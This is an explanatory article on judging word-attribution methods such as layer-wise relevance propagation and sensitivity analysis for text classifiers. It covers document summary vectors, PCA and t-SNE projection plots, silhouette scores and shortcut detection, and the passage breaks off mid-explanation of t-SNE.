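# Judging attribution methods for text without ground-truth explanations: projection plots and quantitative tests

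## Attribution scores for text and the missing answer key

An attribution method scores each part of a trained model's input for its contribution to one output. For a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, the parts are usually words. People use the scores to learn why a classifier assigned a document to a category and whether the same reasons are likely to hold for other documents. But two attribution methods often score the same document differently, and usually nobody has a record of which words the model relied on. Such a record, called a ground-truth explanation, would be an answer key for checking the scores. Without it, researchers have to judge attribution methods by indirect evidence.

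### A newsgroup post about space

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional neural network on 11,314 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts to twenty internet discussion groups. The network put about 80 percent of the 7,532 test posts in the right group, including one from sci.space. The researchers scored the words in that post and coloured them red if they raised the score of a class and blue if they lowered it. One telling word in the post, "weightlessness", never occurs in the training posts. The neural network can still give it weight, whereas a classifier that only counts known words has to ignore it.

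It can do so because its input consists of word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words. The vectors used here have 300 numbers each and come from a method called word2vec. Word2vec learns them from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A post of up to 400 words becomes a table with 300 numbers per word. The network slides a set of filters over the table, each of which responds to some pattern in one, two or three adjacent words (the best version used two). It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the post, computes a weighted sum of these responses for each of the twenty classes, and picks the class with the highest score.

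Before scoring any words, the tester has to choose a target class, whose score the method will explain. It can be the true class, the class the model predicted, or one fixed in advance. Arras and colleagues explained the same space post twice, once for sci.space and once for sci.med, the medical group. The two colourings differ because each shows how the words affect the score of a different class. The choice matters most when the classifier is wrong. Explaining the predicted class then shows which words led the model to the wrong group, and explaining the true class shows which words counted against the right one. With a fixed target, the tester can also list the words that count most for a class across all the test posts. The list for sci.space begins with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8), and the list for sci.med includes "symptoms" (7.3). These values are in the units of the class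 score before the network converts it into a probability.

These scores are signed. A positive score means the word supported the target class, a negative score means it counted against that class, and a score near zero means it had little effect. Some attribution methods give only unsigned scores, which rank words by importance but don't show whether a word supported the class or counted against it.

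### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The scores above come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. At the output, the target class holds its own score as "relevance" and every other class holds zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its value:

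$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of the upper neuron $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of the lower neuron $j$, meaning its value times the connection weight.

Suppose an upper neuron has a relevance of 2 and a value of 4, the sum of contributions of 3, 2 and −1 from three lower neurons. The lower neurons get 3/4, 2/4 and −1/4 of the relevance, or 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which add up to 2. Under this conservation rule, the total relevance in each layer equals the total in the layer above, so the scores at the input add up to the class score. The third neuron gets a negative amount because it lowered the upper neuron's value. If the upper neuron had counted against the class, its relevance would have been negative and all three signs would flip. Applying the same rule down to the input lets LRP mark words that count as evidence against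 a class.

In practice the totals match only approximately, and how closely depends on the treatment of biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If the neuron in the example has a bias of 1, its value becomes 5. The three lower neurons now receive 1.2, 0.8 and −0.4, or 1.6 in all, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the bias. The 2016 version avoids this loss by spreading the bias evenly over the inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that leaves the bias's share with the bias, so the scores add up to the output exactly only if all biases are set to zero. Both versions also add a small constant to the denominator, because contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce very large shares.

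Where the network keeps only a filter's strongest response, LRP gives all the relevance to the position that produced it. Many words in a post therefore get little or no relevance, and the colouring is sparse. This sparsity helps the reader, as Arras and colleagues point out, but it comes from the design of this particular network and is weak evidence about LRP in general.

At the end of the pass, LRP has scored each of the 300 components of each word's vector. Researchers can add up the 300 scores to get one score per word, or keep them separate. The choice makes a difference when they use the scores to combine word vectors into a document summary vector.

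### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis (SA) is the simpler method, and Arras and colleagues use it as the rival to LRP. It scores each input number by the squared gradient of the class score with respect to that number:

$$R_i=\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how steeply the class score $s_c$ changes with a small change in the input $x_i$. Suppose a model's score is $3a-2b$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the score is −1. LRP gives $a$ a relevance of 3 and $b$ a relevance of −4, which add up to the score. SA squares the gradient, so it gives them 9 and 4. This ranks $a$ first but does not show that $b$ made the score negative. If $b$ were 0, it would contribute nothing and its LRP relevance would be 0, but SA would still give it a 4.

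Squaring removes the gradient's sign, but skipping the squaring would not fix the method, because the sign of a raw gradient only shows which way the score would move if the input rose. If $b$ is −2 in the tiny model, the gradient is still −2, although $b$ now adds 4 to the score. Components of word vectors are often negative, so this case is common. To get a contribution, one has to multiply the gradient by the input, a method called Input×Gradient. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), this method coincides with a standard form of LRP on networks that have no biases and use the simplest common activation function.

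So a low SA score can at best indicate no influence, never evidence against the prediction. LRP is not better in every respect, though. In the transformer networks behind current language models, it has to treat some parts of the computation as fixed in order to divide up the score at all. Gradients need no such simplification, according to the 2025 study by Arras and colleagues, but they explain the slope of the output rather than the output itself.

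### The same methods on language models

Newsgroup classifiers are old, but attribution methods are still used, including on language models. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a token takes the place of the target class. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that gradient methods always explain a single number, whether it is the score of a class or the log-likelihood of a token.

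Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to study mistakes by Qwen3 language models. They looked for the first token at which a model went wrong, found an alternative token that would have corrected the mistake, and explained the difference between the two tokens' scores. Inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens on a benchmark of agent tasks. The method gave useful signals for some failures but not others. Its reach was also limited because the team found clean pairs of tokens for only 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

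Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared a wider set of methods on Llama and Mistral models. The set included plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one), DeepLIFT (which compares neuron activity with that on a reference input), raw attention weights, and two methods that alter tokens and observe how the output changes. No method scored best on every measure. The comparison methods in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) include occlusion, which masks tokens and records the change in the output, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many such alterations. Such methods matter for commercial models behind an interface, because outsiders have no access to gradients or attention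 weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) observes.

Some of this work now scores the model's internal components instead of words. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) score neurons, attention heads and individual weights, and compare their method with others, including Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP.

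### Why there is rarely an answer key

Researchers can construct an answer key for special cases. In their 2025 study, Arras and colleagues used subject–verb agreement. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is" because of the word "keys", so a good attribution method should put most of its positive relevance on that word. The test is sensible, but its answer key comes from grammar and not from the model, which might get the verb right in some other way. Artificial datasets with a planted clue have the same weakness, because researchers have to assume that the model learned to use the clue.

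No rule of grammar determines whether a post belongs to sci.space. A post about a shuttle launch may contain dozens of words that are each enough to identify the newsgroup, and the network might use any combination of them. Human highlights are not a reliable answer key, because people would mark the words they find relevant and a classifier may use others.

In the newsgroup experiment, Arras and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on word frequencies, which was about as accurate as the neural network. Its thirty strongest words for sci.space include "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training posts, and 79 percent of those occurrences are in sci.space. No human annotator would highlight it, but it did raise the classifier's score. We can check this because a word's contribution in a linear classifier is its weight times its frequency value. The researchers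 conclude that the neural network is, subjectively, better at identifying relevant words. That is a fair criticism of the linear classifier but not of the attribution scores, which correctly showed that the classifier had learned to recognise names.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. The scores for "henry" are faithful but implausible. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous, because a method that always highlighted "orbit" would look right even when the model had used the name. If an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution method, and you can't tell which from the explanation alone.

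Agreement between methods can't replace an answer key either. Sarpong and Commey describe a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the reference input is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second input if the reference is (1, 0). Neither answer is wrong, because each compares the input with a different reference. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

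Three kinds of evidence can substitute for ground-truth explanations. Researchers can use the scores to turn each document into a vector, plot the vectors, and check whether documents on the same topic appear close together. They can measure how well the classes separate in the full vector space instead of in a plot. Or they can intervene, for example by deleting the highest-scoring words and recording how the model's output changes.

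### What researchers check in practice

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33 percent relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. This share fell over the period. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 percent of the papers and user studies in 22 percent. Most of the papers with quantitative evaluation measured only one or two properties, and when they measured only one, it was often plausibility.

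Newer counts measure different things, so they can't show whether the one-third figure has changed. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56 percent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and 11 percent as including user studies. These figures count what papers claimed, and the researchers checked only 25 sampled answers from the model, agreeing with 88 percent of them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found tests with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers, though they searched for terms in titles and abstracts and will have missed some. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 percent of whom said they did not know how to check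 the quality of an explanation.

Plots and separation measures come closest to testing what the review by Nauta and colleagues calls "target discriminativeness". An explanation has this property if another model can predict the right target, such as the class label, from the explanation alone. Researchers can test it by training a second classifier on the explanations, or clustering them, and comparing the result with the true labels. Nauta and colleagues list this property under contrastivity, which concerns how well explanations distinguish one target from another. They list faithfulness separately, as "correctness", and the tests they list for it include deleting words from the input and altering the model itself.

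## Turning attribution scores into document vectors

To check whether documents on the same topic have similar explanations, researchers need a way to compare scores across documents. They can't compare the raw scores word by word, because a 50-word post has 50 scores and a 400-word post has 400, and the fifth word of one post doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) multiplied each word's vector by the word's score and added up the results. This gives one vector per document, with as many numbers as a single word vector. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, the same team named it a document summary vector.

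The idea relies on word2vec representing relationships between meanings as regular directions in the vector space. If this carries over to sums of word vectors, a post whose highest-scoring words are "orbit" and "shuttle" should be near one whose highest-scoring words are "spacecraft" and "moon", even if they share no words.

### From word scores to one vector

The tester first picks a target class and runs the attribution method, which gives a score $R_{i,t}$ to component $i$ of the vector of word $t$. Adding up a word's component scores gives its word score, $R_t=\sum_i R_{i,t}$. The summary vector $d$ is then the weighted sum of the word vectors, where $x_{i,t}$ is component $i$ of word $t$:

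$$d_i=\sum_t R_t\,x_{i,t}$$

Finally, the tester divides $d$ by its length so that every document vector has length 1. This method is word-level weighting because each word gets a single score.

Suppose word vectors had only two components, roughly "space" and "medicine", and a document consisted of three words:

| Word | Vector | Score for "space" | Score for "medicine" | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
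| orbit | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| patient | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | (1.75, −0.25) | (−0.25, 1.75) | (1.5, 1.5) |

With "space" as the target, "orbit" contributes 2 × (0.9, 0.1) = (1.8, 0.2), "patient" contributes −0.5 × (0.1, 0.9) = (−0.05, −0.45), and "the" contributes nothing. Their sum, scaled to length 1, is (0.99, −0.14). With "medicine" as the target, the scaled vector is (−0.14, 0.99). Although both vectors represent the same document, they are 1.6 apart, and the maximum distance between vectors of length 1 is 2.

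The negative scores widen this gap. If the method gave only unsigned scores, with 0.5 in place of −0.5, the sums would be (1.85, 0.65) and (0.65, 1.85), and the distance after scaling would be 0.87. Signed methods such as LRP can therefore separate documents with different targets more than unsigned methods such as SA.

### Words with more than one meaning

Word-level weighting scales a word's whole vector, which causes trouble when the word is ambiguous. Word2vec has one vector for "capsule", whether it means a spacecraft or a pill. Suppose this vector is (0.6, 0.6), where the first component represents space and the second medicine, and LRP gives them scores of 1.2 and −0.3 for the target "space". The word score is the sum, 0.9, so word-level weighting adds (0.54, 0.54) to the document vector, increasing the medicine component as much as the space component.

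Element-wise weighting skips the word score and multiplies each component by its own score:

$$d_i=\sum_t R_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$$

Now "capsule" adds (0.72, −0.18), which keeps the space part and turns the medical part slightly negative. Arras and colleagues recommend this version for ambiguous words because it extracts only the relevant part of each word's vector. In the toy example, each component stands for one topic, but single components of real word2vec vectors rarely have such a clear meaning, so it is uncertain how well the argument applies to them.

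Element-wise weighting also has a drawback when the scores come from LRP. A component's LRP score is roughly the gradient times the component's value. Weighting multiplies by the value again, which squares it, so the sign of the result depends only on the gradient. If the gradient is 2, a word with a value of 0.5 in that component adds 0.5 to the document vector, and so does a word with a value of −0.5. The document vector therefore reflects what the model responds to for the target class more than what the words mean. Element-wise SA does not have this problem because it multiplies the squared gradient by the value, which preserves the value's sign.

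### The bag-of-words variant

The linear classifier in the newsgroup experiment was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes. It ignores word order and uses no word vectors. Its input is a list of 70,631 numbers, one for each word in the training vocabulary, most of them zero for any given post. For a word that occurs in the post, the number is its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the post but rare elsewhere. The LRP score of word $i$ for class $c$ is its weight times this value, plus an equal share of the bias:

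$$R_i=w_{c,i}\,x_i+\frac{b_c}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of different words in the post. The summary vector is simply the list of these scores, with zeros for absent words:

$$d_i=R_i\,\tilde{x}_i$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is 1 if the word occurs in the post and 0 if not. This keeps every word's score separate. On the other hand, "doctor" and "physician" are as unrelated as "doctor" and "orbit", so two posts look similar only if they share scored words. SA is cruder still in this setting. It gives a word the score $w_{c,i}^2$, which is the same in every post that contains the word, however often it occurs.

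### The newsgroup experiment

Arras and colleagues built summary vectors for the test posts of 20 Newsgroups. The posts are spread evenly over the twenty groups, and the test posts come from a different period than the training posts. The researchers removed headers, punctuation and numbers but kept common words such as "the". They assigned a vector of zeros to words without a word2vec vector, so those words can't contribute to the summary.

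The researchers compared three convolutional networks with the SVM:

| Classifier | Adjacent words per filter | Filters | Test accuracy | Length of summary vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 1 | 600 | 79.79% | 300 |
| CNN2 | 2 | 800 | 80.19% | 300 |
| CNN3 | 3 | 600 | 79.75% | 300 |
| SVM | – | – | 80.10% | 70,631 |

The best network classifies about seven more of the 7,532 posts correctly than the SVM does, so a large difference between their summary vectors can't be due to one classifier being much more accurate. Their accuracies are this close partly because Arras and colleagues tuned the SVM by cross-validation but stopped tuning the networks once they performed reasonably well.

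### Choices that change the vectors

**Target class.** Arras and colleagues built each summary vector by explaining the class the model predicted. They describe the procedure as unsupervised because it never uses the true labels, which are also unknown in real use. But CNN2 misclassifies about 1,500 test posts, and each of these gets a vector that explains the wrong class. More generally, explaining any single class lets a class label influence the vector, which can make classes look better separated than the evidence warrants.

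**Pooling of gradients.** Adding up SA's scores over a word's components gives the squared norm of the gradient, and taking the square root gives the plain norm. If two words have gradients with norms of 5 and 1, the first counts five times as much as the second under the plain norm and 25 times as much under the squared norm. Both rank the words in the same order, so a test that deletes words by score gives the same result with either, but the document vectors differ. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras and colleagues found that the squared norm produced plots about as good as those of word-level LRP, while the plain norm produced dense, partly overlapping clusters.

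One argument for the squared norm is that it is additive, so the scores of components add up to the score of the word, and the scores of words add up to the score of a phrase. The sum of absolute gradients is also additive. In their 2025 study of transformers, Arras and colleagues tried both and reported whichever did better, which they could determine because the study had ground-truth explanations.

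Adding up raw gradients with their signs is riskier because positive and negative values can cancel. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, note that −1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same average as four zeros. Taking absolute values avoids this cancellation, but in their work on image networks it gave some importance to almost everything.

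The tester scales each document vector to length 1. Without scaling, a long post, or one with a very high class score, could have a much longer vector than a short post on the same topic and lie far from it. The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, so distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. Scaling also gives the same vector whether the tester adds or averages the weighted word vectors, and whatever units the scores are in.

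But scaling document vectors to the same length hides how strong the evidence was. A post with one weakly relevant word gets a vector as long as that of a post full of words about spacecraft. With word-level weighting, the vector for a one-word post keeps nothing of the word's score except its sign. When Arras and colleagues measured how well the vectors predict a post's class, they left out the 25 test posts that had at most one word after cleaning.

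**Class-blind baselines.** Some of the grouping would appear without any attribution method, because posts about space contain space words. To see how much, Arras and colleagues also built vectors with weights that use no class information. One baseline gives every word the same weight. The other is TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in the post by a rarity factor:

$$1+\log\frac{1+N}{1+n_w}$$

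Here $N$ is the number of training posts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word in every training post gets a factor of 1 and a word in ten posts gets about 7.9. When adding word vectors, the tester needs only the rarity factor as a weight, since the sum already counts repeated words. In the bag-of-words variant, equal weights make the summary a list of ones and zeros.

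Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, used an equal-weight baseline on other kinds of text, averaging the word vectors instead of adding them. They had several classifiers predict each document's class from its vector. On Yelp reviews, a classifier that labels each document by the ones most similar to it was right 72.5 percent of the time with equal weights, 92.75 percent with LRP weights and 69.25 percent with gradient weights. The gradient result is weak evidence about SA with squared gradients, because Xiong and colleagues added up raw signed gradients, which can cancel out. They also write that LRP gave larger weights to words relevant to the actual class label, which suggests that they explained the true class. If so, the vectors already depended on the labels that the classifiers were supposed to predict.

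The result on a bank's customer reports is weaker than it looks. LRP weights reached 100 percent accuracy, against 94.59 percent for equal weights. But all the accuracies for this dataset are multiples of 1/37, so the test apparently covered only 37 reports, and the difference is just two reports.

### What changes with transformers

Word2vec gives "capsule" the same vector in every document. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each token, plus information about its position, but every layer then mixes in information from other tokens. After a few layers, "capsule" next to "astronaut" has a different vector from "capsule" next to "dose". This may solve part of the ambiguity problem before any weighting. LRP can score single components at any layer, so both formulas still work, but the tester has to choose which layer's vectors to add up.

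Attribution scores become harder to assign to individual words in later layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each later vector in BERT, a twelve-layer transformer. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor in 30 percent of cases. A high score for "orbit" in a late layer may therefore be due largely to the words around it.

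However, the vectors keep some information about their original tokens. Brunner and colleagues used a simple linear transformation to match 93 percent of the final vectors to the right input token. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also reports less mixing in BERT than researchers had thought.

The last layer is a poor choice for a standard BERT classifier. As described in *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), such a classifier passes only the vector of a special token, which serves as a summary of the text, to the output. The final vectors of all other tokens have no effect on the class score, so LRP and SA both give them zero. With word-level weighting, only the special token is left in the sum, and scaling then removes everything but the sign of its score. The document vector is then the model's own summary of the document, so the tester learns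 almost nothing about the attribution method.

Late layers also spoil the class-blind baselines. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided the sentence vectors of a 50-category dataset into non-overlapping clusters that each contained only one category. The vectors from standard-sized BERT formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to one task, and 51 after it, close to the minimum of 50. For tasks whose labels were already easy to separate, fine-tuning moved them further apart. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) similarly describes the last layers of a fine-tuned model as more specific to the task and harder to trace back to the original tokens.

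An equal-weight sum of such vectors therefore contains class information, even though its weights do not. Testers can avoid this problem by using the model's input vectors. If they use a later layer, they should compare the attribution weights with equal weights on the same layer, so that fine-tuning helps both sums equally.

### Comparing the scores directly

A weighted sum loses information because different word scores can produce the same vector. In the three-word document, a score of 2 for "the" and 0 for the other words gives (1, 1). A score of 1 each for "orbit" and "patient" and 0 for "the" also gives (1, 1). The summary vectors are identical even though the first explanation credits a word with no topic and the second credits two topical words. This can happen in any document with more words than vector components. For a post of 400 words and vectors of 300 components, infinitely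 many sets of word scores produce the same sum. Brunner and colleagues proved a similar result for attention weights, which are also used to combine vectors. Two attribution methods can therefore score the words differently and still produce the same plot.

The alternative is to compare the scores themselves, without word vectors. This requires either a shared set of positions for the scores, such as the SVM's vocabulary list, or a shared text. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a shared text to compare 239 language models. They gave every model the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and used Input×Gradient to score each token of a question for its effect on each possible answer. To account for differences in how models split text into tokens, they spread each token's score evenly over its characters and then added up the character scores in each word. This produced roughly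 100,000 scores per model, which they compressed with a random projection that approximately preserves distances. Models from the same family tended to end up close together.

Each point on this map is a model, not a document. The method can't map different newsgroup posts because their word positions don't correspond, but it could show whether two attribution methods score the same posts alike. Wang and colleagues also explained every possible answer, so they didn't have to pick a single target. Testers could do the same for newsgroup posts by computing a post's summary vector for each of the twenty groups and joining these vectors into one list of 6,000 numbers. Neither the true nor the predicted label would then affect the post's position.

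## Drawing a projection plot and knowing what it hides

A document summary vector made from word2vec vectors has 300 components, too many to plot directly. A projection plot reduces each vector to two numbers and draws it as a dot. If an attribution method has found the words that matter for each topic, posts on the same topic should form a group of dots. Researchers usually get the two numbers from principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. PCA keeps as much of the overall variation as it can, while t-SNE and UMAP prioritise keeping each vector close to its nearest neighbours.

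### PCA and the newsgroup plots

PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The plot shows each vector's position along the first two directions. These directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two make up 8 out of 10, so the plot keeps 80 percent of the variance, the most that any linear projection onto two axes can keep.

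With text, the first two components can keep a far lower share of the variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers from a language model. The first two components kept only 6.6 percent of the variance, and the PCA plot was a fuzzy cloud. But t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors had distinct groups for topics such as video games and mathematics, so a shapeless PCA plot doesn't prove that the documents have no groups.

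Arras and colleagues used PCA for all their newsgroup plots. This is how Arras and colleagues describe the ones in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*:

| Weights | Neural network (CNN2) | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise LRP | Clear-cut clusters | – |
| Word-level LRP | Looser groups | Partly cross-shaped |
| Element-wise SA | Looser groups | – |
| Word-level SA | Looser groups | Partly cross-shaped |
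| TF-IDF | No such structure | No particular structure |
| Equal weights | No such structure | No particular structure |

The plots in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* showed much the same pattern. Arras and colleagues found that element-wise SA separated the clusters slightly better than word-level weights did, and that element-wise LRP separated them clearly. Equal weights did worst, and TF-IDF weights gave a similar plot to equal weights.

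The equal-weight plots are an important control. They use the same word2vec vectors as the LRP plots, so word2vec alone can't account for the clusters. The LRP weights must have added information, though some of it may be the predicted class, which the researchers chose as the output for LRP to explain.

The comparison between the neural network and the SVM is less convincing. Arras and colleagues read the plots as a sign that the network is more explainable, but the SVM's vectors also have 70,631 components, one for each word, while the network's have 300. Two axes therefore probably show much less of the SVM's vectors. Having a separate component for each word could also explain the cross. If posts of one class share a few heavily weighted words, they spread out along one direction, posts of another class spread out along a second, and the rest stay near the middle.

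These plots use fewer colours than there are classes. 20 Newsgroups has twenty classes, but the researchers coloured the dots by five top-level topics in one paper and six in the other. Posts from sci.space and sci.med get the same colour, so a reader can't see whether the two groups separate. Coarse colours also hide some mistakes, because a dot's position depends on the predicted class and its colour on the true one. If the network mistakes one computer newsgroup for another, the dot may sit among the wrong posts and still match their colour.

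Twenty classes would be hard to tell apart on two axes, even with twenty colours. If the class centres were all equally far apart, they would span 19 dimensions, and any two of those dimensions would keep only 2/19, or about 11 percent, of the variance between the centres. Most classes would overlap in the plot despite being well separated in the full space.

### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE gives up on keeping overall variation and concentrates on neighbours. It first turns distances into affinities, which measure how strongly each vector counts another as a neighbour. For vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the affinity is

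$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

For each $i$, the affinities add up to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly they fall off with distance. t-SNE adjusts each vector's width separately until the perplexity of its affinities matches a value the tester chooses. Perplexity is roughly a number of neighbours. If a post's affinities were spread evenly over just 30 other posts, their entropy would be $\log_2 30$ and their perplexity 30. A post in a crowded region gets a small width and an isolated post gets a large one, so the density of dots in the final plot is a poor guide to the density of the data.

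The method then averages the two directions, so that each pair of vectors has one affinity:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of vectors. The dots $y_i$ on the page get affinities of their own, from a formula that falls off more slowly with distance:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The slower fall-off gives moderately distant vectors more room on the page and keeps the dots from crowding together. Finally, t-SNE moves the dots around by gradient descent to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

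$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a high $P_{ij}$ and a low $Q_{ij}$, meaning neighbours that the plot places far apart, adds a lot to this sum. Distances between faraway groups affect it much less. The sum also has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

UMAP works in a similar way. De Bodt and colleagues explain that both methods behave like physical systems in which neighbours attract one another and all points repel one another until the forces balance. UMAP uses stronger attraction, which produces tighter clusters with more white space between them, so some of that white space comes from the choice of method. The axes in both kinds of plot have no meaning of their own, unlike the axes of a PCA plot, which are fixed combinations of the original components.

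### What a plot can reveal

A plot can show something that nobody thought to measure, whereas a separation score measures only how well known classes separate on average. De Bodt and colleagues report that such plots have revealed a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as wrong labels and duplicated samples in other datasets. In a newsgroup plot, a tight cluster of dots might be copies of one message. A single dot in a group of another colour might be a post with the wrong label, or one that the network misclassified. If one class splits into two groups, the classifier may be using two different kinds of evidence for it.

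In image classification, researchers found a striking case of this last kind. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups the explanations of many predictions. It first runs LRP on every image of a class, which gives a map of relevant pixels for each image. A clustering algorithm then sorts the maps, and a t-SNE plot helps people to inspect the result. For an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, the horse images fell into four groups:

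- images in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider
- images in which it relied on hurdles and other riding equipment
- portrait-format images in which it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner
- landscape-format images in which it relied on such a tag

About a fifth of the horse images had a source tag. The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps and confirmed its role by changing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They call such shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

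The analysis also revealed a fault that people had missed when checking individual maps. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square. Aeroplane pictures tend to have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding looked distinctive. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed substantially.

A separation score would not have found either shortcut. The tagged and untagged images are all labelled "horse", and a cue that reliably marks a class can even make the class look better separated. Similarly, in the newsgroup data, posts that the SVM recognises by the name "henry" might form their own group within sci.space, and a score for sci.space as a whole would count them as well separated.

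Later work also combined clustering with plotting. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) feeds an intermediate result of the clustering, instead of the raw maps, into t-SNE or UMAP. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested the approach on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Half of the zeros were red, and all the other digits were white. The explanations for zeros formed two clusters, one for images the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. This is good evidence that the approach can find an obvious shortcut, though real ones are rarely this clean. The approach is easier to apply to images than to text, because pictures of the same size have the same pixel positions. For posts of different lengths, researchers would have to cluster the summary vectors.

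### Different data, the same t-SNE plot

A t-SNE plot of the summary vectors can show two compact groups with a wide gap between them even when the vectors themselves are not well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that data with almost any degree of separation can produce the same plot.

To measure separation they use the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. If $a$ is the point's average distance to the rest of its class and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other class, its score is

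$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A dataset's score is the average of its points' scores. It is close to 1 when classes are tight and far apart, near 0 when they are barely separated, and negative when points lie closer to another class than to their own.

Imagine two classes in which any two posts of the same class have a squared distance of 1 and any two posts of different classes have a squared distance of 9. Then add 100 to every squared distance:

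| | Squared distance within a class | Squared distance between classes | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 | 101 | 109 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |

In the original data, posts of different classes are three times as far apart as posts of the same class. After the change they are only 4 percent farther apart, and the separation has almost vanished. But t-SNE gives the same plot for both, because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance changes each exponential in the affinity formula by the same factor:

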